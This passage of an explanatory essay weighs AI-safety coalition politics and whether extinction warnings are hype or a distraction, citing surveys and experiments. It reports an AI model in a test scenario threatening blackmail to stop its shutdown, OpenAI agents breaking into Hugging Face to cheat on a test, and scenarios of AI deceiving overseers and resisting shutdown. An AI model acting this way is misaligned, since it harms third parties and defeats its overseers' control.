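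His comparison with Brexit is weaker. He points out that the Leave campaign united people who had little else in common, and that UKIP, the party most associated with it, did badly after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later drew many Leave voters to another party, Reform UK, by campaigning on immigration. Movements can evidently change their demands, but they usually do so to suit their supporters. A safety group whose supporters care mainly about something else therefore still has reason to worry.

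Leicht also thinks a badly run movement would do damage. Politicians notice 5,000 angry callers because they suggest a wider public mood, and will take them less seriously if a donor turns out to have organised the calls. Moderate safety groups would also suffer by association with extremists, since they share funders and a name. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, which seemed to support Leicht's view. The 20-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer drew nearly the opposite lesson, suggesting that safety advocates had sounded the alarm before building a coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

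Leicht would prefer small organisations, each speaking for one group on one issue, such as artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material. One advantage, he writes, is that such groups "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused".

That remark would alarm the critics. Leicht wants these groups to represent their members credibly, but if safety donors funded an artists' group partly because nobody would connect it with safety, the artists would have good reason to ask whose priorities it served. His approach is meant to protect safety advocates from capture, but it would also make it harder to see if they had captured another group.

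### The junior partner

Leicht applied his argument to a bill in March 2026, after Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing congresswoman from New York, proposed banning new data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. *Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) argued that nearly all the other interests behind such a bill have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies" than catastrophic risk, so the sponsors will give up what safety advocates want when they have to compromise. Congress might, for instance, stop construction but not limit how companies develop models internally.

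Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* took up the point soon afterwards, calling safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill, he spoke at length about extinction and she did not. The article questioned whether extinction would remain a topic once she inherited his following. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, had also accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

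A partial victory can be worse for safety advocates than for their partners. A resident who stops a data centre has won, even if the company builds it in another country. Leicht would call that a defeat, because he thinks that if only the United States pauses, the money, chips and researchers will move somewhere with less democratic control. He thinks a pause needs an enforceable international treaty, and that politicians facing an election would take credit for a domestic ban and put off the treaty.

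*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply by a supporter of a pause, predicts that national-security officials would oppose an American pause and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answered that this requires officials who are strong enough to delay a popular measure for months or years but don't block it entirely. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* also says that some safety advocates would welcome the delay from a data-centre ban even without the other measures.

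Banning data centres may not delay AI much. Andy Masley, an effective altruist known for correcting exaggerated claims about AI's environmental impact, cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would set AI progress back by about 5 to 10 hours. The estimate assumes that companies would not build the blocked centres elsewhere, but they probably would. Masley also worries that voters will see a ban on data centres as the tough position and regulation of AI models as the soft one. A politician who has backed a ban would then seem to have dealt with AI, and the next bill would look unnecessary. Safety advocates could therefore lose even if no one bargained against them. Masley calls these opinions speculative, and he thinks the backlash against data centres is somewhere between neutral and mildly harmful for safety.

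The junior-partner argument is persuasive about most bargaining, but the larger group doesn't always have more power. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and has 65. If the unions could persuade ten senators to abandon it and the safety groups only two, the sponsors can ignore the safety groups. If the bill has 61 votes, losing two would defeat it, so the safety groups can bargain as hard as the unions. But they would have to be willing to defeat a bill they partly liked, and their partners might not believe they would do it. Large organisations also sometimes support a small partner's demands unchanged, as the actors' union did when it endorsed SB 1047.

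### One word for different aims

In February 2026 Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, asked other safety advocates online what they thought of the joint protest he was planning with Pull the Plug, which campaigns mainly on present harms. Miller (2026) said that in his experience most people in AI safety favour broad protests in theory, but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't emphasise existential risk. One respondent doubted that most people in AI safety favour such protests even in theory, because many worry about "conflationary alliances".

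The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls an alliance "conflationary" when its members rally around the same word but mean different things by it. His example in *Conflationary Alliances* is justice. People with different ideas of justice can fight for it together, but they must constantly choose between clarifying the word, which may expose their disagreements, and leaving it vague, which keeps them united. He suggests that "safety" may work the same way.

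The data-centre bill shows how this could go wrong. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" when she announced it, but Transformer reports that she was describing immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. The bill doesn't define "safe" either. Marchers don't need a shared definition, but an official deciding whether to lift the ban would need one. The official might accept evidence that hiring software no longer discriminates, or might demand proof that the most advanced models can't escape control. Part of the coalition would then find it had won very little.

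Brian Chen, on the other side of the debate, distrusts the label "AI safety" for much the same reason. The same weak law could disappoint both him and the sceptics in Miller's discussion.

Another participant in the discussion was more worried about confusing the public. This person wants people to understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human, and that nobody knows how to control it reliably, but listeners tend to picture a better chatbot. Talk of present harms therefore seemed to this participant "more of a distraction than a help". Critics make the same complaint about talk of extinction, which they say distracts from present harms.

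The participant also thought that only radical policies would help, such as banning private individuals from owning more than eight AI processors. Politicians would be unlikely to agree to that unless they understood the danger, so a crowd angry about something else would help little. An advocate who only wants companies to publish their safety tests can be less particular about why people support the demand.

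Miller dealt with the problem by keeping the two groups' brands distinct. PauseAI UK had its own sign-up page and its own demands about slowing the most advanced AI. This may be enough for a protest, although one marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) that "generic" opposition to big technology companies had overshadowed extinction. Keeping the groups distinct is harder in a bill, which can have only one text.

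*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* would have safety organisations keep an even greater distance from other causes. It gives the example of an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth but also posts constantly about zoning reform, which would lead people to doubt the warning. The essay argues that safety organisations should have no institutional opinion on anything else, so that the public does not come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, as happened with climate change. But a safety group that follows this rule has little to offer an ally. A union that marches for a treaty on superintelligence may expect support in its next strike, and the safety group would have to refuse. One reader replied that safety advocates' aversion to the left had already done harm, because it let many of them join AI companies they should have opposed.

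Some evidence suggests that political arguments about AI do not cause the kind of polarisation feared in the essay. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The narratives changed which policies people preferred, but reduced support for extreme petitions and made people less likely to take political action. This could make a mass movement harder to recruit, although narratives about extinction might have a different effect.

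### The case for joining anyway

Transformer's main reply to Leicht is that safety advocates have more to fear from their own insularity. They deliberately kept the public out because they thought publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. That concern had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on the danger helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But their silence left the public argument to industry lobbyists and populist politicians. It also made outsiders suspicious of a small community with ties to the companies it warns about. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

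Leicht fears that a coalition would make extinction a lower priority, but Transformer points out that the public already ranks it last among its concerns about AI. Alexander McCoy adds that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she could not act without public support. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that even among organisations that follow AI policy closely, fewer than 1% of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI explicitly mentioned existential risk. For these reasons, although Transformer had called safety a junior partner, it concluded that populism may be the only way to get safety a hearing.

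*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that a movement against AI is forming whether or not Leicht wants one, so safety advocates should join it and try to steer it. Leicht agrees that the movement is coming, but doubts that safety advocates can steer it precisely enough to get a treaty. He thinks they may have just enough influence to discredit their own position.

Some safety advocates reply that a group too weak to steer a coalition is also too weak to win alone. That is right about any law that needs 60 senators, but less convincing about work in which expertise counts for more than votes, such as designing tests or advising an agency. Leicht's programme starts with roughly this kind of work. He wants disclosure rules and whistleblower protection first, then independent audits, and later some narrow regulations based on what the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens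 if the auditors find that a system is too dangerous to continue. Anyone who expects that finding will need many allies and may not have time to select them by motive.

Leicht (2026) concedes in *Seductive Salience* that broad coalitions are good at stopping proposals. Leicht observes that artists in Nashville and listeners to Steve Bannon's show could help defeat a proposal to block state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should contain. They would have to agree on much more to write a law themselves.

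### Money and numbers

The critics fear that rich safety groups will absorb them, and safety advocates fear that larger groups will outvote them. Both can be right, because an organisation's funding affects which campaigns it can keep running and whether it survives, while the size of its membership affects which clauses a legislator dares to drop from a bill. For example, a small digital-rights group might come to depend on a safety donor in the same year that Congress drops the donor's favourite clause to please the unions.

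Which fear is more reasonable also depends on who is allying with whom. PauseAI says it has had about $600,000 since 2023, which would not buy much influence over Randi Weingarten's teachers' union, so PauseAI has more reason to worry in that alliance. But a small tenants' group that takes a grant from Coefficient Giving has more reason to worry than its funder does.

Money can partly make up for a lack of members, since it pays for advertising and election campaigns. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected many employees of AI companies to become very rich when their companies went public. He suggested that if they spread their political spending widely enough, nobody would have an incentive to lead a backlash against it. Critics who worry about capture would find that worse than the present situation.

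Researchers could test whether the fear of absorption is justified by comparing how organisations' work changed after they received a grant with how it changed at similar organisations that applied and were rejected. A change of subject alone would prove little, because almost everyone in technology policy now talks more about advanced AI. The most informative cases would be ones where the donor and the group's members wanted opposite things, for example if a group stopped opposing data centres after a donor who favours them began to pay its staff.

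Testing the fear of losing a vote would require the successive drafts of a jointly supported bill and a record of who asked for each change. If the clauses on catastrophic risk regularly disappeared first, Leicht would have a strong case. He warns that safety groups risk acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He cites their rejection of a House draft bill whose preemption of state laws their allies opposed, though he acknowledges that the groups also expected a better deal later. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is also a weak test. Transformer gave it almost no chance of becoming law, and legislators have little reason to bargain hard over a bill that is unlikely to pass.

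## Whether extinction warnings are hype that serves the companies

Many critics would not consider working on a bill to address extinction risk, because they think warnings about that risk are advertising. People who call the warnings "hype" may mean that AI systems can't do what the warnings assume, that the warnings benefit AI companies, or that the people who issue them don't believe them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a warning that benefits a company may still be sincere, and an insincere warning may still be true.

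### What the systems can do

Bender and Hanna have made the best-known case for the first claim. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, as Phillips summarises it, they describe AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly makes things up. A language model does predict text one piece at a time, and Bender has long argued that nothing can learn what words mean from patterns of words alone. In a 2020 paper, she and the linguist Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns to imitate their messages convincingly, but when a bear attacks one of them and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, it can't help because it knows nothing about bears or sticks.

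In their podcast episode on Sanders's panel, Bender and Hanna applied similar reasoning to AI agents. Bender described agents as text-extruding machines that people have connected to other software, so that they take "random actions" in the world. Tegmark had told the panel about an experiment in which an AI learned from a company's email that an executive was having an affair, and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled its shutdown. Bender said that Anthropic had written interactive fiction with its model, Claude, and that Claude had continued the story. She is right that Anthropic invented the company and the executive.

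Hanna also objected to the tests that companies use to measure progress. One of them, SWE-bench, consists of real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. The best model solved about 2% in late 2023, and by spring 2026 a model from Anthropic solved 93.9%. Hanna said such scores lack validity, meaning that a model can do well on the test without being able to do a programmer's job. Bender added that companies don't disclose their training data, so the answers may have been in it. A model that had memorized the answers to 40 of 100 problems and could solve half of any new ones would score 70% instead of 50%.

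The critics were right to be suspicious of the coding benchmark SWE-bench. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the widely used Verified version had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training.

But much of the recent evidence does not come from benchmarks. AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Models could not have memorised these solutions, because nobody had written them before. Agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person at least a day. Hanna scoffed when Krueger told the panel that leading companies use AI to write nearly all their code and are trying to automate their research. AI now writes most of those companies' code. *Trump's AI stance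 is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development.

Agents have also acted against real targets. During a security test in July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Unlike the blackmail story, this happened on another company's computers. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI. The agents worked together for days to find answers to the test, so "random actions" describes their behaviour poorly. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar announcement about its own models within about a week of OpenAI's.

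The octopus argument did not predict any of this, partly because companies no longer train models only to imitate text. Engineers also give a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that runs correctly, and adjust the model to make the methods that worked more likely. The model still produces text one piece at a time, but its training now rewards correct answers as well as plausible text.

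The record therefore refutes the claim that these systems are too weak to do difficult or dangerous things. It does not settle whether they understand anything, but the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on whether the agents understood what they were doing. The record also does not show that AI is reliable. The most impressive results come from work that somebody can check, such as a proof or a program. A decision about welfare benefits can't be checked in the same way, so a model that helps to solve a famous problem may still wrongly cut off someone's payments.

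Bender also said on the podcast that superintelligence is "never gonna happen". She could still be right, because no system yet surpasses people at nearly all mental work. But Krueger told the panel that when people say AI will never do something, it usually can already do it or does it within a year. His remark was ridiculed, but so far it has held up better than the ridicule.

The critics have a better complaint about forecasts, because outsiders have to trust predictions that rest partly on models only the companies have seen. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated at least a 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Hanna dismissed the number as "random". *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October Clark thought full self-improvement more likely in 2027 than in 2028.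 It also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a friend at Anthropic who, citing inside information, expects AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Patel said that people who believe this should publish their evidence.

### From capability to extinction

Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing American magazine, asked on X how AI would kill literally everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the usual answers. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple essential infrastructure. A system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Or AI might improve itself faster than people can understand or contain. Each of these scenarios requires other conditions besides great capability.

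A person who fears the loss of control could write the risk over the next decade as a product:

P(extinction) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(humans lose control, if someone builds it) × P(everyone dies, if humans lose control)

If superintelligence is impossible, the first number is zero and the others don't matter, but zero is hard to defend after 2026. A critic who raises the first number to 50% and puts the others at 20% and 10% gets a risk of 1%. Someone who agrees about the first number but puts the others at 50% and 40% gets 10%. All these numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out deliberate misuse, but it shows how two people can agree about what AI can do and still disagree tenfold about the risk of extinction.

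The July break-in is some evidence about the second number, because the agents ignored limits that people had set. It is much weaker evidence about the third, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI's staff eventually noticed and stopped them.

People inside the companies also make conditional predictions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), he considers the risk from existing models low but worries about rapid progress and self-improvement. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, expects humanity to lose control permanently if someone builds superintelligence without better ways of aligning it. A critic can acknowledge everything AI has done so far and still doubt these predictions.

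### Who gains from the warnings

The second claim would hold even if the danger were real. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history and sociology of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021, mainly to criticise academics and journalists. He complained that they accepted companies' boasts and merely turned them into warnings. For example, if an advertising firm boasts that it can steer people's behaviour and a critic warns that it can, readers come to fear the product but also to believe that it works.

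AI companies can now both boast about AI and warn about it. Bender told the BBC that the companies' alarming statements belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She thinks the statements also distract people from environmental damage and exploited workers, an effect that researchers can measure separately.

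In September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction is a convenient way for them to avoid addressing the harms their products already do, whatever they really believe. She does not accuse them of lying, but she finds the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

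The timing has other possible explanations. The July break-ins had just happened, and more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had called that month for a way to pace development. Lennard also notes that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm, which would be surprising if the warnings were a sales pitch.

Gebru says more about what the executives want. In an interview with Duran, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she said the "coded message" is that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the warnings to defence contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. She added that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares.

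Two weeks later Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale shows that years of talk about catastrophe did not scare investors away, but not that the talk attracted them, since Anthropic also had some of the best models in the world. Neither selling shares nor refusing to sell them is evidence for a theory that can explain both.

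A clear benefit to AI companies would not make the warnings false, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm makers gain when people worry about it. But the benefit is a reason to check an executive's claims against evidence from people who have nothing to sell, and to ask what the company wants legislators to do in response.

### What the companies have lobbied for

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or rule-making process comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Gebru thinks this is already happening with AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty products as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid being "liable through existing laws".

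She had a good example in the voluntary safety standards that Trump and a group of executives had signed at the White House two days earlier. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the executives. A company that breaks a voluntary standard may be embarrassed, but it has not broken the law.

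Other critics make nearly the opposite accusation. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), they say Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would benefit them as the dominant companies. A licence that requires a hundred lawyers, for example, is a nuisance to OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. This accusation implies that the companies should be lobbying for strict rules, whereas Gebru's implies that they should be lobbying for weak ones.

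OpenAI's record fits Gebru's version better. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate he would support a new agency to license the most powerful models. A month later *Time* revealed that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to make its AI Act less burdensome, arguing that general-purpose systems like its own were not inherently high-risk. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks, and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes to that bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. It has also financed Public First, a political group that supports candidates who favour AI safety laws. Anthropic's record fits Gebru's version less well, though a critic could suspect it of wanting rules that suit an incumbent.

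Other parts of the industry have spent heavily to prevent regulation. Leading the Future, the political committee launched in August 2025, got its first money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. The committee also supported preempting state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them.

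Bores lost, but the candidate who beat him has also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. By then Leading the Future was spending some of its money on politicians who supported AI safety measures, perhaps because voters wanted those measures.

Supporters of the industry also attacked the people issuing the warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine surged immediately after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups, including Leading the Future.

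Johnston found his material by searching for keywords and then identifying accounts that promoted the attacks, so his figures can't measure the industry's share of scepticism about extinction. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. He has an interest in the dispute himself, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct.

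Someone may have paid for some of the other attacks. Model Republic, which also published Johnston's study, traced shortened links in influencers' posts to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. In its November article *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote at least two dozen articles or other pages about AI. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", many called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke" or defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China, and only three were cautious about AI. One post was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment, and the links do not show who paid for most of the campaigns.

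Investors would be unlikely to spend this much on discrediting the warnings if they were good for the whole industry. But interests within the industry differ. Nvidia sells more chips if nobody limits AI, and a venture capital firm with shares in many start-ups may fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Anthropic may win customers by seeming responsible. Criti-hype could therefore help one company while seriously hurting another.

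Both sides have also argued that existing law is enough. The accounts in Johnston's study often said that liability laws could replace regulation, and writers on the left have argued that the government should start by using the laws it has. Gebru wants companies to face those laws, whereas many of the accounts wanted to avoid new ones. This agreement doesn't make Gebru a tool of the industry, just as agreeing with Altman about extinction doesn't make PauseAI one. Existing laws can be useful. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and the voluntary standards did not stop them.

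For a union deciding whether to support a bill, the lobbying record is more useful than an opinion about Altman's motives. Gebru's suspicion of voluntary standards is justified. But the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed is hard to call self-regulation, because it would prohibit the product the leading companies say they are trying to build. The temporary pause in their bill is less clear, because it could protect the companies with the best models from competitors. A union might ask for an end date or for limits on what those companies can do during the pause.

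### Whether the speakers believe it

After Coxon resigned, the British socialist writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" that the industry had promoted for more than a decade "as a PR game". Coxon's resignation post, which more than 100 million people saw, had already said that the fears he described were not "a marketing stunt". He said executives toned down their fears for the press and expressed them more openly in private.

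Coxon, who is 27, had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has equity in OpenAI, so he did not give up every financial interest. But accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is a risky way to raise the value of its shares. (A firm believer in criti-hype might reply that it is exactly what he would do.)

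Coxon's accusations were also more limited than a publicity stunt would require. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate, given how hard they are competing, rather than fake. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

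Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men still worked for Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the messages could be "PR and marketing".

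But a company doesn't usually market a product it is building by having its own expert say the company doesn't know how to control it. Axios compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

These statements are good evidence that Coxon, Hubinger and Marks are sincere, but weaker evidence that people who build AI are sincere in general, because Hubinger and Marks work on safety, and people who already fear AI are more likely to choose that work. Their sincerity also doesn't make the 10% figure accurate.

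Musk's sincerity is harder to judge. Gebru told Duran that she asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change, and he answered that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI did not exist for most of that year, so he can't have invented the fear to sell its shares. But he then co-founded OpenAI and later started another AI company. Executives often explain such choices by saying that a less careful competitor would build the technology anyway. They can believe this sincerely even though it also lets them do what they wanted to do.

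Some leading critics think the warnings are sincere. On the podcast, Maréchal complained that Washington's policy experts cling to a "polite fiction that nobody actually believes this stuff". She thinks many people do believe it, and she wants the experts to see how strange those beliefs are. When Duran said that the billionaires like to picture themselves as heroes in a cosmic struggle, Gebru agreed that they want to save the world. Seymour's charge of a publicity game is therefore hard to combine with Maréchal's charge of fanaticism when both are made against the same person.

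Seymour's charge is harder still to apply to people outside the companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Some independent advocates may depend on donors who profited from AI, which is a reason to look at their funding.

### What a critic can still refuse

If AI systems are this capable, some reasons for refusing an alliance become much weaker. Maréchal said progressives could not honestly connect their proposals with a danger that is "made up". She can still say that extinction is unlikely, but that is a matter of degree, and people often insure themselves against unlikely disasters. The New York socialists' slogan that alarm and hype are "the same story" is even harder to defend, because it gives no reason to treat a documented break-in as a sales pitch.

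Other objections don't depend on AI being weak. A powerful model can still misidentify Robert Williams, and workers who demand less surveillance can still get a safety law that requires an annual audit instead. A mathematical proof doesn't settle who should set a coalition's priorities, or whether a tenants' group can safely take a donor's money. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview with Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru also objected to a "corporate-driven agenda" in which researchers pretend they have unlimited data and chips. Someone could share that objection and still admit that the resulting systems work.

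Maréchal expects labour rights to weaken if owners stop needing workers, yet on the podcast she doubted that machines could fully do any part of her job, such as mentoring colleagues or negotiating. If she is underestimating them, her fear for labour becomes more urgent, and unions have more reason to campaign with people who want to ban superintelligence. Unions should also then be warier of people who only want it to obey its owners.

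Critics can also keep their distance from executives without rejecting independent advocates. A union could refuse to appear with Altman, whose company gains from the publicity, and still join PauseAI in supporting a binding bill. It could do this without telling its members that AI is about to kill them, though it would probably have to stop calling AI autocomplete, at least in front of programmers who have seen an agent finish a day's work.

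## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Many critics think extinction warnings draw attention away from more urgent problems, such as surveillance, biased software and badly paid data work. A warning could do this even if it were sincere and accurate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and agreed to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argued that the AI industry instead "floods the zone with potential future risks". Whether the warnings actually divert attention is a separate question from what executives intend, and it needs its own evidence.

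Extinction warnings might reduce public concern about present harms, news coverage of them, the time lawmakers spend on them, and money for research and campaigns about them. For each of these, critics have to show that the amount is lower than it would have been without the warnings. A fall in the share devoted to present harms doesn't show this, because the total may have grown. Suppose newspapers run 100 stories a month on AI's harms, 5 of them about extinction, and a year later run 1,000, 150 of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen from 95% to 85%, but the number has risen from 95 to 850.

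*Views on AI aren't binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), notes that the two camps disagree even about how much they compete for a fixed supply of resources. A philosophical analysis, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), found the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms largely unsupported, because attention to those harms had held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. This is evidence against the claim that attention fell, but attention might have grown faster without the warnings.

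### Public concern

The best evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

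Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome is within ten years, and how much it would matter. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
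| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses at once.

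Only one of the seven effects on immediate harms is negative. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not recur in Study 3, whose published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely among people like its participants. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so Study 3 did not test whether British readers react differently.

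The experiments also can't show what years of warnings do. The control group had lived through the open letters and front-page interviews of 2023, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably seen many already. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a voter has one vote and a volunteer has limited time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a later review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against the distraction of individuals but not of institutions.

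Later surveys are consistent with the experiments. In spring 2026, after about two more years of warnings, YouGov still found more Americans very concerned about bias than about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of them from the Seismic Foundation, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. They wanted messages that would mobilise people, so they had no reason to play down extinction's appeal. If people have little interest in extinction, warnings about it are unlikely to distract them from other issues. The warnings therefore probably don't reduce public concern about present harms, although there is much less evidence on lasting effects than on immediate ones.

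### News coverage

Editors have to choose which stories go on the front page because space is limited. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to categorize the harms each article reported. An article could count in several categories.

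| Type of risk | Share of 16,312 articles reporting harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Extinction and loss of control were therefore a minor theme, even in a period that included both of the 2023 letters. The environmental figure gives critics stronger grounds for complaint, because almost four times as many articles raised existential risks as raised AI's use of energy and water. However, most of these articles appeared before the backlash against data centres.

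The counts are rough, and they give a passing mention the same weight as a front-page story. In a test sample, the model put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls. They also dropped the categories that the model handled badly, including the structure of power, which many critics consider the main issue.

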